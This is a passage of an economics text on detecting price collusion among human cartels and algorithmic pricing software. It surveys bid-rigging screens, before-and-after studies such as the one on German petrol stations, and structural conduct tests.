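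Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, describe a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino that rigged almost every contract from 1999 to 2005. At compulsory weekly meetings, the cartel allocated contracts largely to the firms that were nearest or had the least work. Those firms would often have had the lowest costs anyway, so the Bajari-Ye tests frequently failed to detect the cartel, even though it raised prices by an estimated 45% or more.

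### Classifiers trained on known cartels

Huber and Imhof's method uses only the bids. Their data covered 584 Swiss construction tenders and four cartels, including the one in Ticino. The cartels had rigged about half of the tenders, and the rest were held after the cartels had collapsed or an investigation had begun. They calculated several statistics for each tender and trained a program to find the combinations that best separated rigged tenders from competitive ones.

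The most important statistics were the coefficient of variation of the bids in a single tender and a ratio that measures how far the lowest bid sits below the rest. The ratio is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids. If the bids are 100, 102, 105 and 108, it is 0.75. If they are 100, 106, 107 and 108, it is 2.25, as one would expect if the other firms were keeping their bids safely above a chosen winner's.

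The program correctly classified 84% of tenders that were not in its training data. One version missed 17% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15% of the competitive ones. Requiring a higher probability of collusion before flagging a tender reduced false alarms, but the number of missed cartels rose much faster than false alarms fell.

A classifier's accuracy depends on how similar a new market is to the ones it was trained on. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* reports that models trained and tested on a cartel in Okinawa, Japan, were right 88% to 97% of the time. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, tested a newer type of classifier on markets left out of its training. It averaged 91% across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets and 84% across twelve markets in several countries.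 It did badly on American milk auctions, where collusion had barely changed the spread of bids. They also cite earlier work in which accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when some bidders were not in the cartel.

All these programs were trained on detected cartels. Nazzini and Henderson cite an estimate that authorities detect 10% to 30% of cartels. They add that more than 90% of EU prosecutions between 1998 and 2017 began with a leniency application, and that cartels whose members confess may be the least stable ones. A classifier trained on such cartels could therefore be worst at recognising the cartels that last.

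A classifier is also hard to check on a market without convictions. Imhof, Viklund and Huber ran theirs on Californian tenders, where no court had found collusion, and it labelled 94% to 99% of them competitive. An earlier study had also found no evidence of collusion there, but nobody knows whether the bidders colluded.

The problem is worse for autonomous pricing agents, because there are no convictions to learn from. Researchers could train a classifier on simulated markets, where they can test directly whether the agents punish price cuts. But if agents behave differently outside the environment they were trained in, a classifier trained on simulations may fail in real markets.

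However, a screen can find a cartel without training examples. *Screening for Bid-rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2017) combined several simple statistics to examine road-building tenders in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, with no prior suspicion of collusion. The Swiss Competition Commission later issued a decision against a cartel there, although four firms appealed.

### Bids that no competitor should submit

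Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* that winning bids in Japan tended to have strangely few losing bids just above them.

Suppose a firm that bids 100 wins 30% of its auctions. If it bid 101, it would still win 29.9% of them, because its rivals' lowest bid rarely falls between 100 and 101. The higher bid would earn it 1% more per contract and lose it only one in 300 of the contracts it now wins, so it should raise its bid whatever its costs are. If many firms pass up this gain across thousands of auctions, something other than competition must be holding their bids down. In a cartel, the chosen winner may not have to worry about close rivals, because the others have agreed to bid well above it.

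The argument does not require estimating anyone's costs, and it allows bidders to have different information and conditions to change over time. *Data Driven Regulation*, an earlier paper by Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, calls such tests safe because competitive bidders pass them with probability one. The team also uses the tests to calculate the smallest share of auctions that must have been uncompetitive to explain the data.

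*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes related tests that use near ties. If two competing firms submit almost the same sealed bid, which of them is lower should be random. In some Japanese auctions, all the firms had to bid again when every first bid exceeded a secret maximum. The firm with the lowest first bid was also lowest in the second round more than 95% of the time, even when the first round had been almost a tie. The second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

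Another version checks whether narrow winners are unusually likely to be incumbents, the firms that already held the contract. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed to let each incumbent keep its school-milk contracts. About 80% of narrow winners were incumbents, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio the shares were roughly 50% and 43%, a difference too small for the test to reject competition. The test therefore worked in a milk market, the kind of market where the classifier did badly.

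### Signs that software may not leave

Most of these screens test for habits that human cartels developed in sealed-bid auctions. By contrast, online sellers post their prices publicly, can change them many times a day, and share the customers instead of competing for a single contract.

Rigid prices are the least reliable sign to carry over from human cartels, because two programs can both reprice within minutes of a cost change without a meeting to agree on new prices. Coordinated prices might still respond less to costs than competitive prices do, because prices near the monopoly level already drive many buyers away. In the model market, raising the unit cost from 1 to 1.10 raises the competitive price by 0.09 but the monopoly price by only 0.03.

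Changes in demand have the opposite effect. If buyers value both products 0.10 more, the competitive price rises by 0.01 and the monopoly price by 0.07. A screen for low variance would then flag competing sellers and miss coordinated ones. The exact numbers depend on the logit demand formula, but this pattern makes the screen a poor choice for hotel rooms or flights, where pricing software mostly responds to demand.

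Prices can also be rigid because programs have stopped trying alternatives, like the four Gemini agents that stayed at 3.00. But costs and demand never changed in that experiment, so it does not show whether the price would have stayed flat in a real market.

Abrupt price changes are another classic warning sign. The perch price dropped soon after news of an investigation, and a sharp rise can mark the start of a cartel. But prices set by trial-and-error programs may drift upwards over thousands of updates, and language-model agents can set high prices from the first round, leaving no earlier competitive period for comparison. A sudden change is more likely when a seller installs new software, and economists use such breaks to work out when sellers did so.

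Nazzini and Henderson also list sudden price drops followed by a return to the old level, which can indicate that a cartel has punished a member for cheating. Calvano's programs behaved this way when the researchers forced a price cut. If such programs repriced every few minutes, the episode could be over within an hour. Most authorities that collect prices automatically do so at most once a day, so they could miss it. Better demand data might also make these episodes rarer, because a program would be less likely to mistake a fall in demand for a rival's secret price cut.

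Bid rotation, in which firms take turns to win, exists because each contract has only one winner. Two shops can both sell at 1.70 every day, so they don't need to take turns.

### The screens applied to the five pairs

The table below shows the results of three of the screens for the five pairs, assuming that unit costs drift up and down by 0.10 and that the authority can track these changes. The last column uses a version of the Chassang test adapted to posted prices, which checks whether a seller would have earned more by charging a different price, given the prices its rival actually charged.

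| Pair | Low variance | Independence and exchangeability | A more profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pair | Flag if both stay at 1.70 as costs change | Flag only if price wars occur | Flag |
| Stuck pair | Flag | No flag, as prices never move | Flag |
| High-cost pair | No flag, as prices move by about 0.08 | No flag if the test allows for normal reactions to a rival's price | No flag if the authority knows the true cost |
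| Leader and learner | Flag for the leader; the learner's price moves by about 0.05 | Flag, as only the learner's price follows costs | Flag for the leader only |
| Shared-model pair | No flag | Flag, as the pricing errors coincide | Flag if the errors keep recurring |

Clearing the high-cost pair with the variance screen does not require its unit cost, 1.26, because only changes in cost matter. If costs never changed, the screen would flag this pair along with the punishing and stuck pairs.

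The independence test becomes less reliable when sellers can see each other's prices. A competing seller in the model market raises its price when its rival does, so the two prices are correlated even without coordination. The near-tie tests fail for a similar reason, because a program that always undercuts its rival by a penny wins every near tie even though it may be competing as hard as it can.

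In the model market, the Chassang test loses its main advantage, which is that it works without knowing firms' costs. In an auction, an isolated winner would gain from a higher bid whatever its costs are. Here, the change that could raise profit is a price cut, and whether it does depends on costs. An authority that believes the high-cost pair's unit cost is 1 would wrongly flag that pair.

The test also assumes that competing sellers maximise their profits. Experienced builders are unlikely to overlook an easy gain in thousands of auctions. With learning programs, however, such a mistake is the main alternative explanation to coordination, so a flag on the stuck pair shows only that its sellers are not maximising their profits.

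Huber and Imhof's classifier could not assess any of the five pairs, because one of its statistics requires at least four bids. When costs are constant, the punishing, stuck and high-cost pairs leave identical records of prices and sales, so a classifier designed for posted prices that uses only those records must give all three the same label.

### Sellers that share a model

Suppose the shared model overestimates demand in a cold week and both sellers charge 1.57 instead of 1.47. Each earns 0.262, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price. A seller that made this mistake alone would earn 0.215, because some of its customers would switch to its rival. Sharing a model removes this penalty for charging too much. A seller might even accept less accurate predictions if its errors then matched its competitor's. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025)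 investigates this possibility with a mathematical model of two firms.

An investigator cannot detect the problem from one seller's price history, because that seller's high prices in cold weeks look the same whether or not its rival made the same mistakes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that tests of one seller's prices can miss coordination that is visible only when sellers' prices are compared.

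Comparing the sellers is therefore necessary, but it is not enough to show whether they coordinated. Honest sellers with different software may use the same weather forecast, buy from the same wholesaler and prepare for the same football match. Bajari and Ye give the example of two builders who rely on a quote from the same subcontractor. If the analyst doesn't know about the quote, the builders' bids will look suspiciously correlated.

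An authority could compare pairs of sellers that use the same model with pairs in the same market that use different ones. Weather and wholesale prices should affect both groups about equally, so a stronger price correlation between sellers with the same model would suggest that the model is responsible. The authority would first have to find out which model each seller uses.

### Sellers that know about the screen

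A cartel that learns how a screen works may be able to avoid it. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They wrote to a random subset of them to explain the test and its result. Afterwards, the test no longer rejected competition for the firms sent a letter, but still rejected it for the others.

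The firms had apparently kept colluding and had learned from the letters to hide the evidence. Their bids did not fall significantly, and more firms bid above the maximum price, where they could not win. A different test still found signs of collusion.

Nazzini and Henderson describe a more encouraging case. In 2013 the market monitor in Alberta, Canada, warned that electricity companies seemed to be revealing their identities through patterns in supposedly anonymous price offers. A machine-learning program could identify the company 86% of the time. After the warning, companies appeared to randomise the decimals in their prices, but within three months the program's accuracy was back up to 82%.

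Abrantes-Metz and colleagues argued that disguising low price variance would be costly for a cartel, because changing and coordinating prices is costly. Software can do both at almost no cost. The French and German competition authorities have suggested that a cartel could program its software to add variation on purpose. A learning program might also add variation without anyone planning it. If a cautious owner penalised the program for failing a known screen, it would learn to pass, and it could do so as easily by varying its high prices as by lowering them.

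### How much a flag is worth

In the same 1,000 markets, 20 of which are coordinated, a weaker screen that catches 80% of the coordinated markets and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 114 markets. Only 16 of those (14%) would be coordinated.

The accuracy figures from procurement studies can therefore mislead. One version of Huber and Imhof's classifier missed 17% of rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15% of competitive ones. About 85% of its flags were correct, because half of the tenders in the sample were rigged. With the same error rates in the 1,000 markets, only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

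In *Detecting Cartels* (2005), Harrington expects structural screens to be much less useful in economies where collusion is rare. They can still narrow the search. Suppose an authority looked only at markets with few sellers and fast repricing, and 20% of those were coordinated. If a screen caught 80% of the coordinated markets and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about two thirds of the markets it flagged would be coordinated.

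Avoiding false alarms can matter more than catching every case. Suppose a test caught only 20% of the coordinated markets but wrongly flagged only one competitive market in 1,000. In the original 1,000 markets, it would raise about five flags, four of them correct, and miss the other 16 coordinated markets. The attraction of the Chassang approach in auctions is that it limits false alarms.

### How authorities use screens

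Huber and Imhof recommend that authorities first flag individual tenders and then check whether the same firms or regions keep appearing. This second step matters because an authority needs a specific suspicion about identifiable firms to justify a surprise search. Imhof, Viklund and Huber note that market-wide evidence rarely meets that standard.

The CMA uses AI to look for bid rigging in British public procurement, and in March 2026 it said it was also screening for algorithmic collusion. It has built the expertise to investigate pricing systems, including how people use them and what prices result. It has not published the statistics it uses or its error rates, and the Japanese experiment is a good reason to keep the details private.

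Screens have uses outside public enforcement too. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari (2012) describe how plaintiffs and defendants use them in American lawsuits, and how companies can use them to decide whether to apply for leniency.

A public buyer that suspects collusion can also act without proving it, by changing the rules of its auctions. Chassang and Kawai suggest hiding the losing bids, which makes it harder for cartel members to check whether everyone kept to the agreement. They found that some Japanese cities paid less after introducing a minimum price. Bids fell in the auctions where a cartel was likely, apparently because its members could no longer punish a cheat with a ruinous price war.

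## Comparing prices before and after sellers adopt algorithms

An authority that knows when sellers installed pricing software can check whether their prices rose afterwards. This avoids an error that affects several screens. An outsider who underestimates the high-cost pair's costs will overstate its margin both before and after the software is installed, so the error cancels out when the two periods are compared. The authority will therefore clear the pair unless its costs changed at the same time.

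Margins can rise after sellers adopt algorithms because the software weakened competition, or because it forecasts demand better than a person did. Comparing sellers with and without rivals helps separate these causes. If better forecasting adds the same amount to every seller's margin, any additional gain among sellers with rivals points to weaker competition. Weaker competition is therefore the better explanation when margins rise a lot for sellers with rivals but not at all for those without.

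### Finding the adopters among German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compares prices before and after the adoption of algorithms at German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database within a minute. The 2020 version covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The average margin, defined as the pump price minus tax and the regional wholesale price, was 8.3 cents a litre. Each postcode counts as a market, and 2,094 of these markets had one station while 1,307 had two.

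No public record shows which stations used pricing software, but trade publications suggested that it became widely available in 2017. The team therefore looked for structural breaks, meaning lasting changes, in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival.

The test treats each week in turn as a possible break. In its simplest form it calculates

F = (S₀ − S₁) / [S₁ / (n − 2)]

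where n is the number of weeks, S₀ is the sum of squared deviations from a single average, and S₁ is the same sum when the weeks before and after the possible break have separate averages. The week with the highest F is the best candidate. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from about 6 changes a day to 9. If that happened halfway through 100 weeks, and the weekly figure otherwise varied with a standard deviation of 2, F would be about 55 in the right week and about 13 in a week 25 weeks too early.

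A break in one measure could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the team counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures broke within four weeks of each other. This identified 3,323 stations, about one in five, and more than half of them appeared to adopt in the spring or summer of 2017. Two team members, Clark and Ershov (2023), write in a summary article that the later version uses four measures, dropping the size of price changes and adding responses to crude oil prices and local weather. It also finds that about 20% of stations adopted.

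### What happened to margins

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that do not. For example, a good manager might install it but would earn higher margins even without it. To address this, the team used an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can subsidise software and train staff, and it is unlikely to decide whether to do so based on conditions at one station.

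For markets with two stations, the team combined the shares for both brands. If 60% of the first brand's other stations and 50% of the second's had adopted, the instrument for adoption by both would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the instrument for adoption by exactly one would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50.

In the 2020 version, average margins rose by 0.9 cents a litre for adopters with rivals in their postcode, with no statistically significant change for adopters without rivals. In two-station markets, margins rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, if both stations adopted, but did not change if only one did. The published paper also finds that margins in three-station markets rose only if all three stations adopted.

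The estimates have changed between versions. In an early abstract, Assad reported 28% for markets where both stations adopted, while Clark and Ershov report almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all of them adopted. The average effect on adopters rose from 9% to about 15%, but the pattern across types of market stayed the same.

In the 2020 version, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Assad's team reasoned that software that could not compete would have raised margins immediately, so the delay suggested that the programs had learned to coordinate. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

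The delay also limits the evidence. Most adopters appeared in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the researchers could observe only about six months of higher margins for a typical pair.

### Online sellers that reset their prices

Pricing software on online marketplaces often just undercuts the cheapest rival. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that sellers who started using such software cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by nearly 10%.

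Two sellers that keep undercutting each other will soon lose most of their profit. Software companies therefore offer resetting rules, which regularly raise the price back to a high level to give rivals a chance to follow. A rival whose software always charges slightly less than the cheapest competitor will follow automatically, without any learning or threat.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to supply, and the cheaper seller serves all the buyers, who together want 20 − p units at price p. A monopolist would charge 10. The sellers take turns to change their prices. One always undercuts its rival by 1. The other does the same until its next price would be 4, and then raises its price to 16 instead. The lower of the two prices falls from 15 to 5, then returns to 15 and falls again. It averages 9.6, almost the monopoly price, even though the sellers undercut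 each other on nearly every turn.

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, Musolff found that resetting eventually raised rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%. A market price that first fell by 9.67% and then rose by 11.4% would end up about where it began, although the two estimates are averages for different groups of products. Price cycles were still rare in the data, but Musolff's model suggests they could become much more common.

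These sellers resemble the leader-and-learner pair. The resetting seller raises its price only because it expects its rival to follow, while the undercutting seller just tries to win the next sale. If an authority compared prices only before and after the first seller adopted software, it would find that consumers benefited and could miss the later price increase.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

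Prices can also rise because one seller reprices faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early every Sunday morning. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

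A slow seller knows that a fast rival will respond to any price it posts, so it has less reason to post a low one. If one seller in the model market reprices weekly and the other responds almost immediately, the slow seller does best by charging 1.63 and the fast one by charging 1.54. These are the same prices as in the most profitable version of the leader-and-learner pair.

The gaps between the five retailers may also have other causes, such as differences in customers or delivery. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to their data and estimated that the pricing technology raised average prices by 5% compared with ordinary simultaneous competition. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law cannot solve this problem because the sellers are not colluding, and proposes regulating when and how firms set prices instead.

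A fast seller can keep a slower rival's price high by threatening to undercut it. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), one seller commits to software that immediately cuts its price if a slower rival charges less than a target. The rival considers only its profit in the current period, so it could not take part in ordinary tacit coordination. In the model market, this threat could hold the slow seller's price at about 2.05 and the fast seller's at about 1.85. The fast seller would earn 0.425 and the slow seller 0.237, which is also the most the slow seller could earn by ignoring the target. Buyers would be slightly worse off than if a monopolist had set both prices.

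Unequal pricing speed would not affect a seller with no rivals, so the test on lone sellers, which was meant to reveal weaker competition, cannot rule it out as an explanation. Comparing cases where one seller adopts an algorithm with cases where two do is more useful, because the possible explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Lone seller adopts | One of two adopts | Both adopt |
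|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasting | Margin rises | Margin rises | Margin rises |
| Unequal speed | No effect | Margin rises | Little effect if they are equally fast |
| Both sellers' rules react instantly to the other's price | No effect | Does not apply | Margin can rise immediately |
| Learned punishment | No effect | Little effect | Margin rises after a delay |
| Too little exploration | Could rise or fall | Could rise or fall | Margin can rise after a delay |
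| **German petrol stations** | No significant change | No change | 38% rise, starting after about a year |

Better forecasting and unequal speed do not explain the German results well. Brown and MacKay say the results could reflect either collusion or both stations' commitment to pricing rules that react to each other. In the model market, if each seller's software instantly matched the other's price, a seller that cut its price from 1.70 to 1.57 would immediately earn less profit, so neither program would need to learn to punish price cuts.

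### More recent evidence

Other studies have found mixed effects. Using Amazon data, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that greater use of algorithms was associated with lower prices for products that were harder to shop around for, relative to other products. Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising, and if their algorithms learn to keep those bids low, the sellers' costs fall and prices may fall too. Coordination between algorithms therefore need not harm buyers.

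Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper also cites a study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that could no longer observe and respond quickly to rivals' prices because of a legal settlement. The study found that differences in pricing speed raised prices. The settlement is useful for research like this because the retailer did not choose its timing to suit market conditions.

People may also stop using software that doesn't make them money. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use an algorithm that colluded when it played against itself. Many adopted it, and when they had to hand over all their pricing decisions, prices were higher at first but declined as others undercut the algorithm, which discouraged further adoption. The paper treats its results as a possible lower bound on the risk, because real firms would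 be more likely to adopt software they believed was profitable.

In March 2026 the CMA named only the studies by Assad's team and by Musolff as real-world evidence of algorithmic collusion, and said researchers had reached no overall consensus.

### How far the German evidence goes

Some of the stations identified as adopters probably never installed the software. If each of a station's three measures had one break, in a random week over three years, at least two breaks would fall within four weeks of each other about 16% of the time. That is close to the one in five stations that the team identified as adopters. But the 16% figure is too high, because many stations did not have three significant breaks, and chance cannot explain why so many breaks fell in the middle of 2017. The results also held when the team required the breaks to fall within two weeks of each other. But a2i, a software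 company whose product a trade magazine had described as available in Germany, told the researchers that it had never been active there.

Assad's team argues that missing some adopters would make the estimated effect too small. This is true of a simple comparison between adopters and other stations, but using an instrument can reverse the bias. Suppose all of brand A's stations adopt, none of brand B's do, and adoption raises margins by 0.63 cents. If the test misses 20% of adopters and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the measured adoption rates will be 80% and 10%. Dividing the 0.63-cent difference in margins by the 0.7 difference in measured adoption rates gives an estimated effect of 0.9 cents. Such errors exaggerate a real effect but do not create a false one.

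The instrument has another weakness. A brand might introduce software at the same time as a new loyalty scheme, and a change in its national pricing policy could look like adoption at many stations. The team found no effect when they substituted the adoption rate of a random brand, and similar results when they used local broadband quality as the instrument. However, the broadband data were not detailed enough for the two-station comparison, so the most important result relies only on brand adoption rates.

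The lone stations were not necessarily monopolies either, since about 94% of all stations had a competitor within five kilometres, sometimes in a neighbouring postcode. The team also tried defining markets by distance. Software that predicts a rival's prices is useful only to a station with a rival, contrary to the further assumption that better forecasting is worth the same to both kinds of station.

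Even if the average effect is correct, it does not prove coordination in a particular market. Margins could have risen by 3.2 cents in every market where both stations adopted algorithms, or by 8 cents in 40% of those markets and not at all in the rest. A court deciding a case against two stations would need to know whether margins rose in their market.

A rise in margins also cannot distinguish the punishing pair from the stuck pair. If both pairs charged 1.47 before adopting software and 1.70 afterwards, both margins rose by 0.23. The delay does not help much, because programs can take a long time either to learn a punishment or to stop exploring. The German stations' quick responses to price cuts are better evidence, since a stuck program would not respond at all. But faster monitoring would also produce quicker cuts under ordinary competition. It does not explain as easily why stations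 did not become more likely to follow price rises, although that finding is still an average across many markets.

### What a register could show

Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities conduct a census of petrol pricing software. A permanent register could also record when each seller switched its software on or off, which company supplied it, and when that company made major updates. Software companies already need much of this information to run their services.

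An authority with exact adoption dates would not have to guess who adopted and when. It could compare markets where every seller had adopted with similar markets where the last seller adopted a year later. It could also compare margins when rivals use the same supplier and when they use different ones, which would be particularly useful for the shared-model pair. The German researchers could not make the second comparison because they did not know which software any station used.

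Temporary software failures might be even more informative. If one seller's pricing software stops working for a week because of a fault at its supplier, the timing probably has nothing to do with local demand. An authority could see how the rival's prices change during that week and after the software is working again. By studying many such failures across markets, it could learn whether prices depend on the programs' reactions to each other.

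Investigators could use a register to find markets where every seller had adopted pricing software and margins later rose, and to identify which companies hold the software and its records. A register would not remove every difference between adopters and other sellers, because firms would still choose when to buy software. It also would not show how a program would respond to a price cut that nobody has made.

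## Structural tests of how sellers behave

A before-and-after comparison is impossible if the sellers have used pricing software since they opened. An authority can instead try a conduct test, which uses estimated demand and costs to find the model of seller behaviour that best explains the observed prices.

Outsiders rarely know a seller's costs, so economists infer them from prices. They estimate how buyers respond to prices, calculate the markup that each kind of behaviour would produce, and subtract each markup from the price. Each remainder is the unit cost the seller must have had if it behaved that way. Economists then ask which of these costs is credible.

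### Working back from price to cost

Suppose both sellers in the model market charge 1.70, so each serves a share s of about 0.435 of buyers. If seller 1 raises its price slightly, it gains s per unit of price increase from the customers who stay. It also loses customers at a rate of s(1 − s)/μ, and loses the markup m on each one. About 77% of them switch to seller 2, which gains customers at a rate of s²/μ.

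Now let seller 1 put a weight w on its rival's profit. A weight of 0 means that it maximises only its own profit, and a weight of 1 means that it maximises the sum of both. At seller 1's best price, the gains and losses from a small change balance:

s + w × m × s²/μ = m × s(1 − s)/μ

Dividing by s and solving for the markup gives

m = μ / (1 − s − w × s)

With μ at 0.25, the price of 1.70 implies a different cost for each weight.

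| Weight on rival's profit | Implied markup | Implied unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| 0.48 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.91 | −0.21 |

Joint profit maximisation would imply a negative cost, which no seller has, so these two are not maximising their joint profit. They could still be coordinating, because the punishing pair also charges 1.70, and every weight up to about 0.96 gives a positive cost. The high-cost pair, with a weight of 0 and a cost of 1.26, fits the data exactly as well as a coordinating pair with a weight of 0.48 and a cost of 1.00.

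Even if an authority knew only that the unit cost was between 0.95 and 1.05, it could put the weight between 0.42 and 0.53 and rule out full competition. But it would also need to be right about demand. If μ were 0.40 instead of 0.25, sellers with a cost of 0.99 would charge 1.70 under full competition.

### Learning from changes in demand

In 1982 the economist Timothy Bresnahan proposed a way to separate behaviour from cost by watching how prices respond when demand changes. His method is simplest when all sellers offer the same product. Price and cost then satisfy

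P = MC − θ × Q × P′(Q)

where MC is the cost of one more unit, Q is the total quantity and P′(Q) is the slope of the demand curve, which is negative. The conduct parameter, θ, is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. It is 1/N if N equal firms each choose their own output independently, which economists call Cournot competition.

Suppose the demand curve is P = 10 − Q. A monopolist with a constant unit cost of 2 would sell 4 units at a price of 6. A competitive industry in which the last unit costs 2 + Q would do the same. If demand shifts up to P = 12 − Q, both sell 5 units at 7, so an observer still can't tell them apart. But if buyers become less sensitive to price and demand rotates around the original point to P = 14 − 2Q, the competitive industry still sells 4 units at 6, while the monopolist sells 3 at 8.

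*Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) proves that once economists have identified demand in a homogeneous goods market, they can recover the conduct parameter θ if and only if something rotates the demand curve.

Berry and Haile showed in 2014 that when products differ, as they usually do, other changes can also be used to test how sellers behave. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including the entry or exit of rivals and changes in the products on sale, a rival's costs or the local population. Any of these can serve as an instrument if it affects the seller's markup but is unrelated to the part of the seller's costs that the economist cannot observe. The second condition is called the exclusion restriction.

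Suppose the two sellers in the model market sell fans, and in a hot month buyers value both products 0.30 more. The high-cost pair would raise its price from 1.70 to 1.73. A pair with a cost of 1.00 and a fixed weight of 0.48 would raise its price from 1.70 to 1.81. An authority that saw a price of 1.73 could keep the weight of 0.48 only by assuming that the unit cost fell from 1.00 to 0.89 just as the weather turned hot. Under the exclusion restriction, the weather does not affect costs, so the authority should prefer the competitive explanation. The test would fail if the heat also raised the wholesale price of fans, because the restriction would no longer hold.

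### Comparing two models

Real data never fit a model perfectly, because the demand estimates contain errors and costs vary for unknown reasons. With enough data, a test that checks one model at a time will reject every candidate, including the one that correctly describes how sellers behave. Duarte and colleagues therefore recommend Rivers and Vuong's 2002 test, which only compares how well two models fit.

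For each model, the economist calculates the implied costs and removes the part that observable things such as wages explain. The lack of fit, L, measures how strongly the remaining cost still moves with the instruments. The test statistic is

T = √n × (L₁ − L₂) / σ

where n is the number of observations and σ measures the random variation in the difference. If T is above 1.96, model 2 fits significantly better, and if it is below −1.96, model 1 does.

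The test fails when the instruments cannot separate the two models, because the difference and its random variation both shrink towards zero. Suppose a price-comparison website closes and buyers become less sensitive to price. In the model market, μ rises to 0.30, but each seller would still serve 43.5% of buyers at a price of 1.70. The high-cost pair would raise its price to 1.77, and the pair with a fixed weight of 0.48 to 1.78. Although the closure has a large effect on prices, the two pairs' new prices are so close that it barely helps to tell them apart.

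Duarte and colleagues show that weak instruments can produce far too many false findings when there is only one instrument or very many. With two to nine instruments, the rate of false findings can exceed its intended level by at most 2.5 percentage points, but the test may have little chance of finding any difference between models. They provide a statistic for diagnosing both problems. When they compared five models of how yogurt manufacturers and shops set prices, some commonly used instruments were so weak that the test had essentially no power. Tests with strong instruments all supported a model in which manufacturers set the retail price. An insignificant result is therefore evidence of competition only if the instruments were strong enough to detect coordination.

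Some newer tests rely less on a demand formula. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) uses the fact that a firm with several products sets each price with its other products in mind. If the suspected firms compete, the characteristics of a firm's own other products should help predict its prices. If they collude, adding the characteristics of its partners' products should improve the prediction. The test compares the two predictions with the Rivers-Vuong method. The authority must name the suspected partners in advance.

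### Coordination that changes with demand

The fan example assumed that coordinating sellers put the same weight on each other's profit every month. Corts (1998), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, showed that estimates of conduct can be badly wrong when this is not true. Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models*, explain that the usual method measures how much the markup changes with demand, whereas the authority wants to know how large the markup is. The two measures agree in a one-round market. They can differ when sellers rely on threats, because those sellers must also keep the price low enough that nobody wants to undercut it, and that limit changes with demand.

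Suppose the coordinating sellers are so impatient that 1.70 is the highest price their threats can support, which happens in the model market when δ is about 0.17 per month. In the hot month, a price of 1.81 would let a seller gain 0.028 by undercutting its rival. If both sellers expect normal weather afterwards, the later punishment would cost that seller only 0.017 in present value, so they can sustain a price of no more than 1.74.

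| Sellers | Unit cost | Price in a normal month | Price in a hot month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost pair | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Coordinating pair with a fixed weight of 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| Coordinating pair at the limit of its threats | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| Stuck pair | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

If the pair charges the highest price its threats can sustain, an economist who assumed a fixed weight would estimate a weight of about 0.1 and a cost of about 1.22, so the sellers would appear to be competing almost fully. Kim and Knittel show that the bias disappears if sellers are patient enough to hold the full monopoly price. Fan and Sullivan (2019) likewise derive weights that change with market conditions when firms collude.

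*Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding* (Puller, 2009) offers a partial solution. The need to deter undercutting adds an unknown term to each firm's pricing decision, but this term is the same for all the colluding firms in a given period. An economist with data on each firm can remove it by comparing firms only within the same period. The method assumes that the firms collude as profitably as their threats allow, and Puller warns that it may fail for other kinds of repeated pricing.

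Learning programs need not meet that assumption, since the price they settle on may depend on how they explored. Puller's comparison also needs differences between firms. The two sellers in the punishing pair have the same costs, prices and sales, so removing what they have in common leaves nothing to analyse.

### Checks against known costs

In a few industries, economists know the true costs and can check the method against them. Kim and Knittel did this for California's wholesale electricity market from 1998 to 2000, where engineers knew how much fuel each power station needed. They measured market power by multiplying the profit margin, as a share of the price, by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. This product equals θ if firms compete as in a one-round market. Its true average was about 0.07. The estimates were 0.063, 0.162 and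 0.226, depending on which of three demand formulas they used.

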